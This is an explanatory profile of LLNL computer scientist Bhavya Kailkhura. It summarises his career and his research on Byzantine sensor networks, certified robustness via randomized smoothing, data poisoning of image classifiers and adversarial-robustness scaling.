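# Bhavya Kailkhura: from Distributed Inference at Syracuse to Trustworthy AI at Lawrence Livermore

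## Who is Bhavya Kailkhura, and how has his career run?

Bhavya Kailkhura is a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. He works on safe and trustworthy machine learning, mostly finding out when a model will fail because its data is noisy, unfamiliar or under attack, and building models that fail less. He earned his doctorate at Syracuse University in 2016 and has worked at LLNL since that year.

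LLNL is a US Department of Energy laboratory and one of the places where the United States designs its nuclear weapons. It is responsible for the safety, security and effectiveness of the stockpile. According to LLNL (2024), its staff assess the weapons in service every year and quantify their confidence that the weapons still meet military requirements. They also lead the modernisation of systems near the end of their service life. The laboratory's other work covers fusion, materials, manufacturing and energy, and it now uses AI across these fields and in stockpile modernisation.

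A laboratory with those duties can't easily rely on a model whose errors are unpredictable. LLNL calls many of its mission-critical applications "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Scientific data also varies in ways that are hard to foresee, and may contain bias, noise, unexpected transformations or deliberate corruption by an adversary. LLNL's stated goal is therefore "assured" machine learning, with rigorous guarantees on robustness (how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change), fairness and privacy.

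Kailkhura made a similar case in the slides for a talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*. He argued that a bad decision can lead to wasted experiments and lost opportunities, and that a slow decision can do as much harm as a wrong one. His examples of such applications were cyber-physical security, health care and the power grid. He called existing AI techniques "quite brittle" because an attacker can design an adversarial example, an input that looks normal to a person but that the model misclassifies. Adversarial examples can be text or graphs as well as images, so they also threaten spam filters and malware detectors.

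### From Syracuse to Livermore

Kailkhura grew up in India, finished a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at 19 and then moved to the United States, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, a profile of him. His staff page, LLNL's *Bhavya Kailkhura*, dates his Syracuse master's degree to 2012 and his doctoral study in electrical and computer engineering to 2012–2016. Pramod K. Varshney supervised the thesis, Kailkhura's *Distributed inference and learning with Byzantine data* (2017), on how a network of sensors can reach sound decisions when some of them send false reports. (LLNL gives the title with "Adversarial" in place of "Byzantine", the field's word for a network member that an attacker controls and that sends false data while appearing normal.)

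Kailkhura's first conference papers came out in 2013, and by the end of 2016 he had published eight journal articles and ten conference papers. One of his student papers was runner-up for a prize at the 2014 Asilomar signal-processing conference.

He first came to LLNL as an intern in 2015. He has since said he came for the freedom to do AI research and the range of problems he could apply it to. He returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and became a staff scientist in 2018.

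His work in those first years was less focused on AI safety than his present job description suggests. His biography for SC17, the 2017 edition of the main supercomputing conference, lists his interests as high-dimensional data analytics, robust statistics and control, and machine learning. The paper he co-wrote for that conference was about predicting how programs perform on a supercomputer when resources are short. Safety became the main theme later, above all in LLNL's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a project he led with money from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the programme through which LLNL funds research of its own choosing.

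President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Late that year, as the Department of Energy was working out its response with the help of its laboratories, the newsletter of LLNL's Data Science Institute (2023) named Kailkhura as an example of the people at Livermore who study the security and reliability of AI.

### His present posts

Kailkhura's job title at LLNL is "Computer Scientist", and he works in the Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC), which LLNL calls its "window" to outside researchers in computer science, applied mathematics and data science. CASC applies high-performance computing to the US nuclear stockpile, cyber and energy security, and intelligence analysis, and does much of this work with universities, companies and other government laboratories. It turned 30 in 2026 and has 12 research groups under its director, Kathryn Mohror. Its staff collected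 more than 350 publication credits in 2025, by LLNL's count.

Kailkhura's route from intern to postdoc to staff scientist is common at CASC, where most postdocs in LLNL's computing organisation work. In his talk slides, he listed his group as the Machine Intelligence Group. Dan Merl leads the group, according to the LLNL Data Science Institute's *DSI Council*, and researches Bayesian inference, causal inference and experimental design.

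His other two roles are in the Data Science Institute, which supports data science across the laboratory. Auten (2024), in *Welcome new DSI team members*, describes its student internships, a consulting service for LLNL scientists who need statistical or machine-learning help, a seminar series, staff courses in AI and an open-data effort. LLNL also uses the institute and the laboratory's AI Innovation Incubator to coordinate its share of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

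Kailkhura sits on the institute's council, which advises on LLNL's data science strategy and helps carry out the institute's activities. He seems to have joined after April 2024, since he was not among the members Auten named that month. Two of those members, Peer-Timo Bremer and Ryan Goldhahn, had been writing papers with him for years.

He also leads the institute's "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area. In that role, according to LLNL's profile of him, he works with teams across the laboratory to promote the safe and secure use of AI. He and his colleagues work with specialists in materials science, energetics and biology to develop ways to evaluate and stress-test models and align them with scientific and national security objectives. He has also made public statements about the risks of AI.

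### Honours

Syracuse gave Kailkhura its All University Doctoral Prize for his dissertation. LLNL dates the prize to 2016, but the SC17 biography, which he supplied or approved as a postdoc, gives 2017.

That is only a guess, because the biography is unsigned and the conference organisers could equally have supplied the later date. Syracuse gives the prize for completed dissertations, and LLNL may have used the year of the degree.

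At LLNL he won the Director's Science and Technology Excellence in Publication Award in 2019 and 2024. In 2024 he also received the Early and Mid-Career Recognition award, which goes to LLNL scientists and engineers between four and 16 years past their last degree. It includes a cash prize and research funding for about a fifth of a person's time for one year. According to LLNL's *2024 Director's Early and Mid-Career Recognition Program*, Kailkhura planned to spend the funding on work with specialists in AI policy and governance and on educational resources. He also wanted access to machines with state-of-the-art graphics processors for his safety research.

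Those awards all come from his university or his employer. An outside body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), made him a Senior Member in 2023. The grade reflects professional standing more than any particular discovery, and it requires extensive experience and documented achievements. About 10% of IEEE members hold it, and it is the highest grade they can apply for.

Two workshop prizes reflect the quality of the research more directly, though workshops are smaller and more specialised than the conferences that host them. The first was a 2022 best-paper award from a workshop on socially responsible machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). LLNL's staff page doesn't include the winning paper's title.

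The second came in 2025 at a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, for "Low-rank Finetuning for LLMs is Inherently Unfair". Low-rank finetuning adapts a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text on request. The method is popular and needs relatively little computing power, but it can leave in place the biases and toxic behaviour that developers are trying to remove, according to LLNL's Data Science Institute (2025). Kailkhura wrote the paper with Ferdinando Fioretto, Saswat Das and Marco Romanelli of the University of Virginia, Cuong Tran of Dyania Health and Zarreen Reza of OpenMined.

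### Publications and collaborators

The computer science bibliography dblp listed 190 entries for him on 20 April 2025: one book, 29 journal articles, 62 conference papers and 98 preprints. That total overstates the number of separate works, because dblp counts a preprint and its published version as two entries. The 92 entries that are not preprints give a better idea of the size of his output, though his share of the work on them varies a lot. The book, *Secure Networked Inference with Unreliable Data Sources* (2018), has three authors, while a 2024 paper on the trustworthiness of language models has about seventy.

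His publishing pace has increased. Of the 62 conference papers, 46 date from 2019 or later, and 15 from 2024 alone. He was first author of everything he published in 2013 and 2014, but of none of the 2024 conference papers. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, so the change probably reflects a move towards supervising and joint projects, which is normal for a researcher at his stage.

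The table gives the years of the first and last joint entries with his main collaborators, as of April 2025.

| Collaborator | Joint entries | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pramod Varshney | 2013–2022 | Decisions from networks with false data |
| Sijia Liu | 2015–2024 | Optimisation without gradients; removing knowledge from language models |
| Jayaraman Thiagarajan | 2016–2023 | Choosing sample points; performance on unfamiliar data |
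| Peer-Timo Bremer | 2016–2023 | Choosing sample points; performance on unfamiliar data |
| Pin-Yu Chen | 2018–2024 | Optimisation without gradients; corrupted training data |
| Kaidi Xu | 2019–2025 | Guarantees of robustness; uncertainty in language models |
| Bo Li | 2020–2025 | Guarantees of robustness; trustworthiness of language models |
| James Diffenderfer | 2021–2025 | Smaller, cheaper models and their robustness |
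| Brian Bartoldson | 2021–2025 | Robustness; efficient training; language models |

At Syracuse, Kailkhura worked mostly with Varshney, Swastik Brahma, Yunghsiang Han and Aditya Vempaty. He kept working with Varshney after moving to LLNL. In 2016, the year after the internship, the two published with Thiagarajan and Bremer on how to spread sample points evenly without arranging them in a regular grid. The four returned to the subject in 2018 in a long article on the design of experiments. This work matters at a laboratory where a single sample may be an expensive experiment or simulation. Kailkhura and Varshney were still publishing together in 2022, on training a model across many machines when some of them are unreliable.

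Thiagarajan and Bremer were Kailkhura's colleagues at LLNL, and Diffenderfer still is. The LLNL poster *Advancing Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, by Anirudh, Bhatia and colleagues, lists all three with Kailkhura. From 2021, Diffenderfer and Bartoldson became his most frequent collaborators at the laboratory. Bartoldson co-wrote all five of Kailkhura's papers that LLNL listed for ICLR 2025 and its workshops.

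Liu, Chen, Xu and Li work outside LLNL, and Kailkhura has done much of his research on attacks and defences with one or more of them. He worked with Liu first, on a 2015 paper with Varshney about sensor networks. In 2021 Kailkhura, Chen, Li and Xue Lin wrote the editorial for a journal collection titled "Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning". LLNL now uses the same phrase for his specialism.

### Materials science

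Kailkhura has also applied machine learning to materials, mainly with Anna Hiszpanski, who leads a materials synthesis group at LLNL, and T. Yong-Jin Han. Their joint papers in dblp cover extracting recipes for nanomaterials from published articles, identifying how molecules pack together in crystals, and predicting the properties of polymers. In a 2025 preprint, Evan Antoniuk, Hiszpanski, Kailkhura and others report that active learning, in which researchers keep choosing new examples to add to the training data, enables models that propose new molecules to extrapolate beyond the data they started with. This is useful because researchers seeking better materials are often looking for something unlike the known ones. Hiszpanski has said, however, that making the material is often the bottleneck. Kailkhura's interest in reliability extends to this work. In 2020 he wrote with Han and Jize Zhang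 about using a model's uncertainty to make materials discovery more trustworthy. In a 2021 paper with Hiszpanski and Han, he used adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs, to get more reliable explanations of the model's predictions.

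## How can a network decide correctly when some of its sensors lie?

Kailkhura's thesis is about distributed inference, which means deciding or estimating something from the reports of many sensors or computers. It was first used for military surveillance and later for spectrum sensing, in which many radios jointly check whether a frequency is free. The sensors are often cheap and left unattended in the open, so an attacker can capture some and reprogram them as Byzantine nodes.

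Engineers had studied noisy links and broken sensors for decades. A broken sensor errs at random, but an attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage and adapt to the network's defences. Kailkhura worked out how many Byzantine nodes (sensors under an attacker's control) various networks can tolerate, and what a designer can do about them.

### The basic result

In the simplest network, every sensor has a direct link to a fusion centre, the node that collects the sensors' reports and decides whether a signal is present. Each sensor takes its own measurement, makes its own yes-or-no decision and sends it as a single bit.

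Let an honest sensor, meaning one the attacker doesn't control, report 1 with probability $P_d$ when the signal is present and $P_f$ when it is absent. Any useful sensor has $P_d > P_f$. Now let each sensor be a Byzantine node with probability $\alpha$, and suppose that Byzantine nodes measure as well as honest ones but always flip the bit. The centre then receives a 1 from any given sensor with probability

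$$P(1 \mid \text{present}) = (1-\alpha)P_d + \alpha(1-P_d)$$

$$P(1 \mid \text{absent}) = (1-\alpha)P_f + \alpha(1-P_f)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-2\alpha)(P_d - P_f)$$

The reports carry information only because of this gap, which shrinks as $\alpha$ grows and vanishes at $\alpha = 1/2$, however good the sensors are. The table shows this for $P_d = 0.8$ and $P_f = 0.2$. The last column gives the error rate for a majority vote among 11 sensors.

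| Share of Byzantine nodes ($\alpha$) | Chance of a 1, signal present | Chance of a 1, signal absent | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

So the damage starts well before half the sensors are compromised. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) call the fusion centre "blind" at $\alpha = 0.5$, because it can do no better than guess from how common the signal was beforehand. They also consider attackers who flip only some of the bits. If a Byzantine node turns a 0 into a 1 with probability $P_{1,0}$ and a 1 into a 0 with probability $P_{0,1}$, the centre goes blind when $\alpha(P_{1,0}+P_{0,1}) = 1$. Neither probability can exceed 1, so under this model an attacker needs at least half the sensors to blind the centre.

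An attacker who controls more than half of the sensors should flip only some of their bits. If the attacker controls 80% of them ($\alpha = 0.8$) and flips every bit, a report is 1 with probability 0.32 when the signal is present and 0.68 when it is absent, so a centre that accounts for this can invert the reports. The attacker could prevent this by flipping each bit with probability 0.625, which makes a 1 equally likely whether or not the signal is present.

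### What each side knows

The best strategies depend on what the attacker and the fusion centre know about each other. A centre that knows the attack should count the 1s and compare the count with a threshold. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the probabilities of a 1 with and without the signal, $P_1$ and $P_0$ for the prior probabilities that the signal is present or absent, and $N$ for the number of sensors. As long as $\pi_1 > \pi_0$, the centre should declare the signal present when the number of 1s exceeds

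$$\frac{\ln\left[(P_0/P_1)\left((1-\pi_0)/(1-\pi_1)\right)^N\right]}{\ln\left[\pi_1(1-\pi_0)\,/\,\pi_0(1-\pi_1)\right]}$$

In the worked example, where the signal is equally likely to be present or absent, this comes to half the sensors. The majority vote in the table is therefore already the best available rule, and no other way of combining those bits would lower the 10%. An attacker with up to half the sensors does best against a centre this well informed by flipping every bit.

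An attacker who doesn't know the centre's rule can still try to make each report as misleading as possible, which doesn't always mean flipping all of them. Kailkhura and colleagues give an example with $P_d = 0.8$, $P_f = 0.1$ and a signal that is present 90% of the time. The attacker should turn 1s into 0s but leave the 0s alone, because the signal is so common that an honest 0 is already wrong two times in three, and flipping it would help the centre.

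They also considered an attacker who knows that the centre always takes a simple majority vote. If the share of Byzantine nodes is small enough, the attacker's best choice is always to flip all the bits, only the 1s or only the 0s. Which of these is best depends on the sensors and on how common the signal is.

### What the 50% figure depends on

The model assumes that sensors err independently of each other, given whether the signal is present or absent, so the centre only has to count 1s. If a jammer or a storm causes errors in many honest sensors at once, 11 sensors provide less information than 11 independent ones would, and the error rates in the table are too low.

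The attackers' errors also have to be independent, since each Byzantine node knows only its own noisy measurement. If the nodes instead pool their measurements and become almost certain whether the signal is present, each can send the wrong answer every time, rather than the opposite of its own guess. With $P_d = 0.8$ and $P_f = 0.2$, the two report probabilities then become equal at $\alpha = 0.375$, so the attacker needs well under half the sensors. Kailkhura and colleagues left collusion to future work.

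The centre also needs to know $P_d$, $P_f$, the prior probabilities and $\alpha$. The authors suggest that it could learn $\alpha$ by watching the reports over time, but they didn't study how, and in the worked example the reports alone aren't enough. If the signal is present half the time, a network with 20% Byzantine nodes produces exactly the same pattern of reports as one with 80%, so the centre needs some outside check on whether the signal was present. If it assumes 20% when the true figure is 80%, it will be wrong about 90% of the time.

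### When sensors relay each other's reports

Distance and limited battery life often rule out a direct link from every sensor to the centre. In a tree network, each node sends its own bit to the node above it, along with all the bits it receives from below. A Byzantine node can flip all of these bits before sending them.

Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines*, say that a node "covers" itself and everything beneath it. They assume that the centre can't trace a bit to its source, because forwarding sender labels costs energy and an attacker could forge them anyway. The attacker can then blind the centre if and only if the Byzantine nodes cover at least half the network:

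$$B_1c_1 + B_2c_2 + \dots + B_Kc_K \ge \frac{N}{2}$$

Here the tree has $N$ nodes on $K$ levels, numbered from the top. $B_k$ is the number of Byzantine nodes on level $k$, and $c_k$ is the number of nodes that each of them covers. Take a tree with levels of two, four and eight nodes, 14 in all. Each top node covers seven nodes, half the tree, so capturing one is enough. An attacker would need three nodes if limited to the middle level, or seven if limited to the bottom. The attacker must still cover 50% of the nodes, but can do so by capturing as few as about 7% of them.

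The formula assumes that no path to the centre contains two Byzantine nodes, since the second could undo the first one's flips. It also measures the information the centre gets from a single bit. A captured node flips all the bits it relays together, so a centre that tracked which branch delivered each bit might still learn something from the pattern.

Kailkhura and colleagues studied how the shape of the tree could help defend the network. They modelled this as a game in which the designer builds the network first and the attacker then spends a fixed budget on capturing nodes, with nodes near the centre using more of it. Two-level problems like this are generally very hard to compute, but this one is easy because adding levels never reduces the share of nodes the attacker can cover, while giving each node more children does reduce it (provided the attacker can't already blind the network).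 The designer should therefore build the tree as shallow and wide as the budget, the hardware and the required number of sensors allow. A follow-up by Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2014), *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks*, added a defence based on each node's reputation.

### Networks with no centre

Some networks have no fusion centre. Each node starts with a measurement, such as the energy it has received, and repeatedly moves its value towards its neighbours' values. Eventually every node holds the same weighted average and compares it with a threshold.

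These nodes exchange numbers instead of single bits, which gives an attacker more room. A flipped bit can only be wrong by one, but a false number can be wrong by any amount. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, assume the worst case, in which the attackers know whether the signal is present. With probability $P$, a Byzantine node adds $D$ to its starting value when there is no signal and subtracts $D$ when there is one. If all nodes are alike and the signal raises an honest node's average reading by $r$, the attack removes the difference between the two averages when the Byzantine share equals

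$$\frac{r}{2PD}$$

With $P = 1$ and $D = 1.5r$, that is a third of the nodes, or two out of six. The formula sets no minimum, because with a larger $D$ fewer nodes are enough, provided nobody notices the strange values.

An ordinary network of this kind has another weakness, because each node sets the weight of its own data. A Byzantine node can give itself a high weight, and nobody can prove that an honest node wouldn't have chosen the same one. Kailkhura and colleagues therefore had the neighbours set the weight. In each round, node $i$ replaces its value $x_i$ with a blend of its own value and its neighbours' values:

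$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \epsilon\sum_{j} w_j\Big)\,x_i + \epsilon\sum_{j} w_j x_j$$

Both sums run over the neighbours $j$ of node $i$. Node $j$'s own neighbours assign its weight $w_j$, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The authors proved that the network still settles on the right weighted average if $\epsilon$ is small enough. The attacker would have to control most of an honest node's neighbours to lower that node's weight unnoticed.

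The neighbours learn good weights from past data. An honest node's readings follow one bell curve when the signal is present and another when it is absent. A node that falsifies only part of the time produces a mixture of two curves in each case. Each node checks which pattern fits a neighbour better, estimates how often and how strongly that neighbour falsifies, and sets the weight to match. Earlier defences mostly excluded suspected nodes, but this one keeps using their data at a suitable weight, and it detected the signal better than exclusion did in the paper's simulations. In a six-node simulation with two Byzantine nodes, four rounds of learning brought performance close to what the network would achieve if it knew the attack exactly.

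The method works only if every node gets feedback on whether the signal was present in those past cases, which is easy to arrange in a trial but may be impossible in the field. It also assumes fixed, error-free links, and attackers who falsify only their starting data and then follow the averaging rule. Kailkhura and his co-authors left out attackers who break the rule because other researchers already had ways to identify them.

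### From detecting signals to training models

Computers that train a model together face much the same problem. Each holds part of the data, works on its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with its neighbours until the copies agree. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview by other researchers, covers inference and learning together and notes that much of the work on both assumes no adversary.

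In *Robust Decentralized Learning Using ADMM with Unreliable Agents* (2017), Li, Kailkhura and colleagues studied a standard training method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). In each round, a computer adjusts its model to fit its own data while a penalty pulls the model towards those of its neighbours. An unreliable computer adds an error to the model it sends out. The paper doesn't restrict the form of the error, so it could come from noise, a fault or an attack.

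They proved that when errors persist, training can get close to the best model without ever reaching it. How close it gets depends on the size of the errors and on the network. Sparse connections slow the spread of errors but also slow the training. For some networks, the proof does not guarantee that training will settle at all.

Their defence, ROAD, has each computer keep a running total of how far each neighbour's model has been from its own. They calculated the largest total that can arise when no computer errs. Once a neighbour's total exceeds this limit, the computer replaces that neighbour's model with its own in every update. An attacker who stays below the limit can introduce only a fixed amount of error over the whole of training. After $T$ rounds, the average model's loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by $T$, so the excess shrinks towards zero.

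In tests with ten computers, three of them unreliable, plain ADMM stalled short of the best solution on a regression task and a simple classification task, while ROAD came close to the error-free result on both. The problems were small and the errors were random noise, so the tests give little evidence of how ROAD would handle a clever attacker. The proof does cover such an attacker, provided that most of each computer's neighbours are reliable and the cost function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate, shallower dips. The cost functions of neural networks generally aren't convex, and the paper suggests extending the analysis to them. The journal version came out in 2022.

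### The book

Kailkhura also used false data as a defence. In the last part of the thesis, trustworthy nodes send corrupted data to mislead an eavesdropper, while the fusion centre can still detect the signal.

Two years after finishing the thesis, Kailkhura published a broader book, *Secure Networked Inference with Unreliable Data Sources*, with two of his Syracuse co-authors (Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney, 2018). It deals with networks whose sensors link directly to the centre, tree networks and networks with no centre. Besides yes-or-no detection, it includes estimating quantities and sorting observations into classes. The book covers both the attacker's and the designer's point of view, and gives rules of thumb for networks too complex to design optimally.

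## How did he carry this into machine learning at Livermore?

False data can mislead a machine-learning model, just as it can mislead a sensor network. Someone can alter the input the model classifies or the examples it learns from. At Livermore, Kailkhura moved from Byzantine nodes, the sensors that send false data, to both of these problems, mainly through "Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning" (20-ERD-014), the LDRD project he led.

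The project dealt with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The cause can be a deliberate attack, bad weather or a noisy camera. According to LLNL's final report, the project's two aims were certification (mathematical ways to verify how robust an already trained model is) and "assured design" (training methods that produce provably robust models). An earlier LLNL summary also included plans for statistical tools to examine and debug trained models. The final report lists 16 papers, some of them quite far from either aim, such as one on generating text. It also suggests uses including threat recognition, asteroid detection and protecting infrastructure.

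### Certifying a prediction

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration to an input below a stated size will change a model's prediction. Testing a model by attacking it can't give this guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. Researchers have broken many defences that had looked sound.

One way to get such a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which Kailkhura used but didn't invent. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a defence with a proven guarantee, and Bai Li and colleagues strengthened the proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee that the method's measurements can support. It works like this:

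1. Make many copies of the input, say a photograph, and add random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise of spread $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the trained classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Take the most common class as the answer.
4. Write $p_A$ for the probability of that class on a noisy copy and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up.

The answer then stays the same for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

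$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could reach this radius by changing one pixel by 163 levels or a thousand pixels by about five levels each.

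The guarantee holds because altering the photograph moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a short way. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probabilities can't change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from the move. With two classes and an alteration of size $d$, the leading class keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

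In the example, an alteration of 0.32 can lower the leading class from 90% to 74% at worst. An alteration of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the majority may flip. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so the method works even for very large networks.

In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, a cautious lower bound on $p_A$, at 99.9% confidence, is about 0.866, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.55. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and for 49% of images the correct label was guaranteed to withstand alterations up to 0.5. A useful guarantee at a radius of 3.0 required much more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 44%, with only 12% guaranteed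 correct at that radius.

### When the training data is false

The certificate applies to a finished model. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) asked what happens to the certificate if someone has tampered with the training data first. In their setting, the attacker picks one class of image and changes its training examples too slightly to see. The labels stay correct, so a person checking the data would find nothing wrong. The victim then trains a new model from scratch, using one of three methods designed to give large certified radii.

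The researchers measured the average certified radius on untouched test images of the target class, counting a misclassified image as zero. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The table gives their results for $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Training method | Handwritten 8s, clean → poisoned | Ships, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 0.90 → 0.33 | 0.52 → 0.06 |
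| MACER, which enlarges the radius directly | 0.92 → 0.43 | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training | 0.90 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.27 |

In the worst case, the guarantee for ships almost disappeared, and the share of ships that the model classified correctly with any guarantee fell from 86% to 27%. The abstract gives the reduction as "more than 30%". That is true of every CIFAR-10 result, but in four of the nine MNIST results the reduction was only 25–27%.

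Older poisoning attacks, which targeted ordinary training, had barely worked against these methods. On CIFAR-10, one such attack cut an ordinary model's accuracy on the target class from 93% to under 1%, but a model trained on noisy images lost less than one percentage point. Robust training therefore protects against some poisoning, but it failed here because the attack targeted the guarantee itself. Data poisoned to attack one training method also weakened models trained by the others.

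The mathematics of smoothing still holds for a poisoned model. The certificate guarantees that a prediction won't change when the input changes slightly, but not that the prediction is right. If bad training data has taught a model to call a ship a truck, the certificate can apply to the answer "truck". Where the model still recognises ships, the small radius accurately reflects how fragile it has become. Mehra and colleagues confirmed this fragility by attacking the poisoned models, which failed under far smaller alterations than the clean ones.

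A guarantee against bad training data has to be separate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it would certify that a prediction would have been the same if someone had modified a certain amount of the training set. Kailkhura later co-wrote a paper, one of the 16 on LLNL's list, on certificates of this kind for systems that learn how to act from recorded data.

The experiments covered only small images, because finding the harmful changes for a dataset as large as ImageNet took too much computation. Mehra and colleagues also proved that, for a simple linear classifier, an attacker who can alter only a tenth of the class needs ten times the distortion for the same effect, which makes the tampering easier to spot.

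### Smaller networks and unfamiliar images

The project also dealt with accidental shifts. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by removing parameters (pruning) or by storing them with fewer bits (quantization). Before 2021, most evidence suggested that it also made models brittle. One earlier group had found that a common pruning method cut accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs by as much as 40%, while accuracy on clean ones stayed high.

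In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), including Kailkhura, suspected that the pruning methods were to blame. They compressed five networks with six methods at five levels, removing between 50% and 95% of the parameters, and trained each combination five times, for a total of 750 compressed networks. They tested these on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects.

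The results depended heavily on the method. Traditional pruning, which removes parameters during or after normal training, made networks worse on corrupted images, as others had found. "Lottery ticket" methods, which are based on the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that can do the job alone, did better. Some of these methods prune a trained network, go back to an early stage of training and train again. They gave modest gains on both clean and corrupted images. Others search a random network for a part that already works, without training the parameters. These gave larger gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean ones. One of them, biprop, which also reduces each parameter to one of two values, came from earlier work by Diffenderfer and Kailkhura.

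Because the compressed networks were small, the team could combine several and still save memory. They trained half the networks in each set on images with added noise and the other half on images with a mixture of other alterations. A selector compared the fine detail in a batch of 100 incoming images with that in the two kinds of training data, then used only the networks trained on the closer match. Their best set of six networks correctly classified 96.8% of clean images and 92.75% of corrupted ones, both records at the time. The previous best method had scored 94.93% and 92.17%, using extra training data and nearly twice the memory.

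The improvement on corrupted images was therefore only about half a point. The memory saving is more impressive, though achieving it in practice would take specialised hardware. The selector also seems best suited to batches in which every image has the same kind of corruption. Diffenderfer and colleagues couldn't explain why only certain pruning methods helped, but they proved a bound on how much the shift can reduce robustness. The bound depends on how far the training alterations are from the corruptions in the images a model is later given. Variety in the training data matters more than quantity because adding more data of the same kind doesn't reduce that distance.

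### Still far from foolproof

In its final report, LLNL says the project "paved the path" to models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations", but Kailkhura's own later papers suggest that such models were still a very long way off.

Those papers test models by letting an attacker change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, which people usually don't notice. An ordinary model then classifies almost none of the images correctly. The main defence, adversarial training, takes a lot of compute because the trainer has to generate new attacked images throughout training. Between 2018 and 2023, the best accuracy on attacked images rose from 44% to 71%.

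For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), Kailkhura and his co-authors trained 320 models to study how much further computing power alone could improve robustness. They found that the best accuracy grew with computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, enough to raise it from 60% to a little over 61%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation.

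That estimate has weak points. The team had no confidence intervals, and its best model reached only 60%. When they copied a published recipe with a reported score of 63.58%, they got 59.92% and couldn't close the gap despite careful checking. They took this as a sign that such recipes are sensitive to small details. They also saw better returns with synthetic training images, but used only a million of them.

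Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went much further in that direction, with up to 300 million synthetic images. The four authors, all at LLNL, called the problem "still unsolved" in their first sentence. They fitted the results of their training runs to a formula for the model's error, or loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

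$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images, so the first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. $E$ is the error that remains no matter how large they get. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and the team let $B$ and $E$ vary with how realistic the synthetic images were.

The formula showed that the previous record-holder was too big for the amount of data it was trained on. With about the same training computation, a model less than a third of its size scored 71.59% on attacked images, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. A larger run reached 73.71% on attacked images and 93.68% on clean ones. Better use of computation helped, which qualifies the 2023 result.

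But the same formula predicts a ceiling near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Matching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what the record model used. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors of the time.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, three people looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average score on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the images "invalid" because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like a different one. No classifier should be expected to recover the original label from those images, and without them the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

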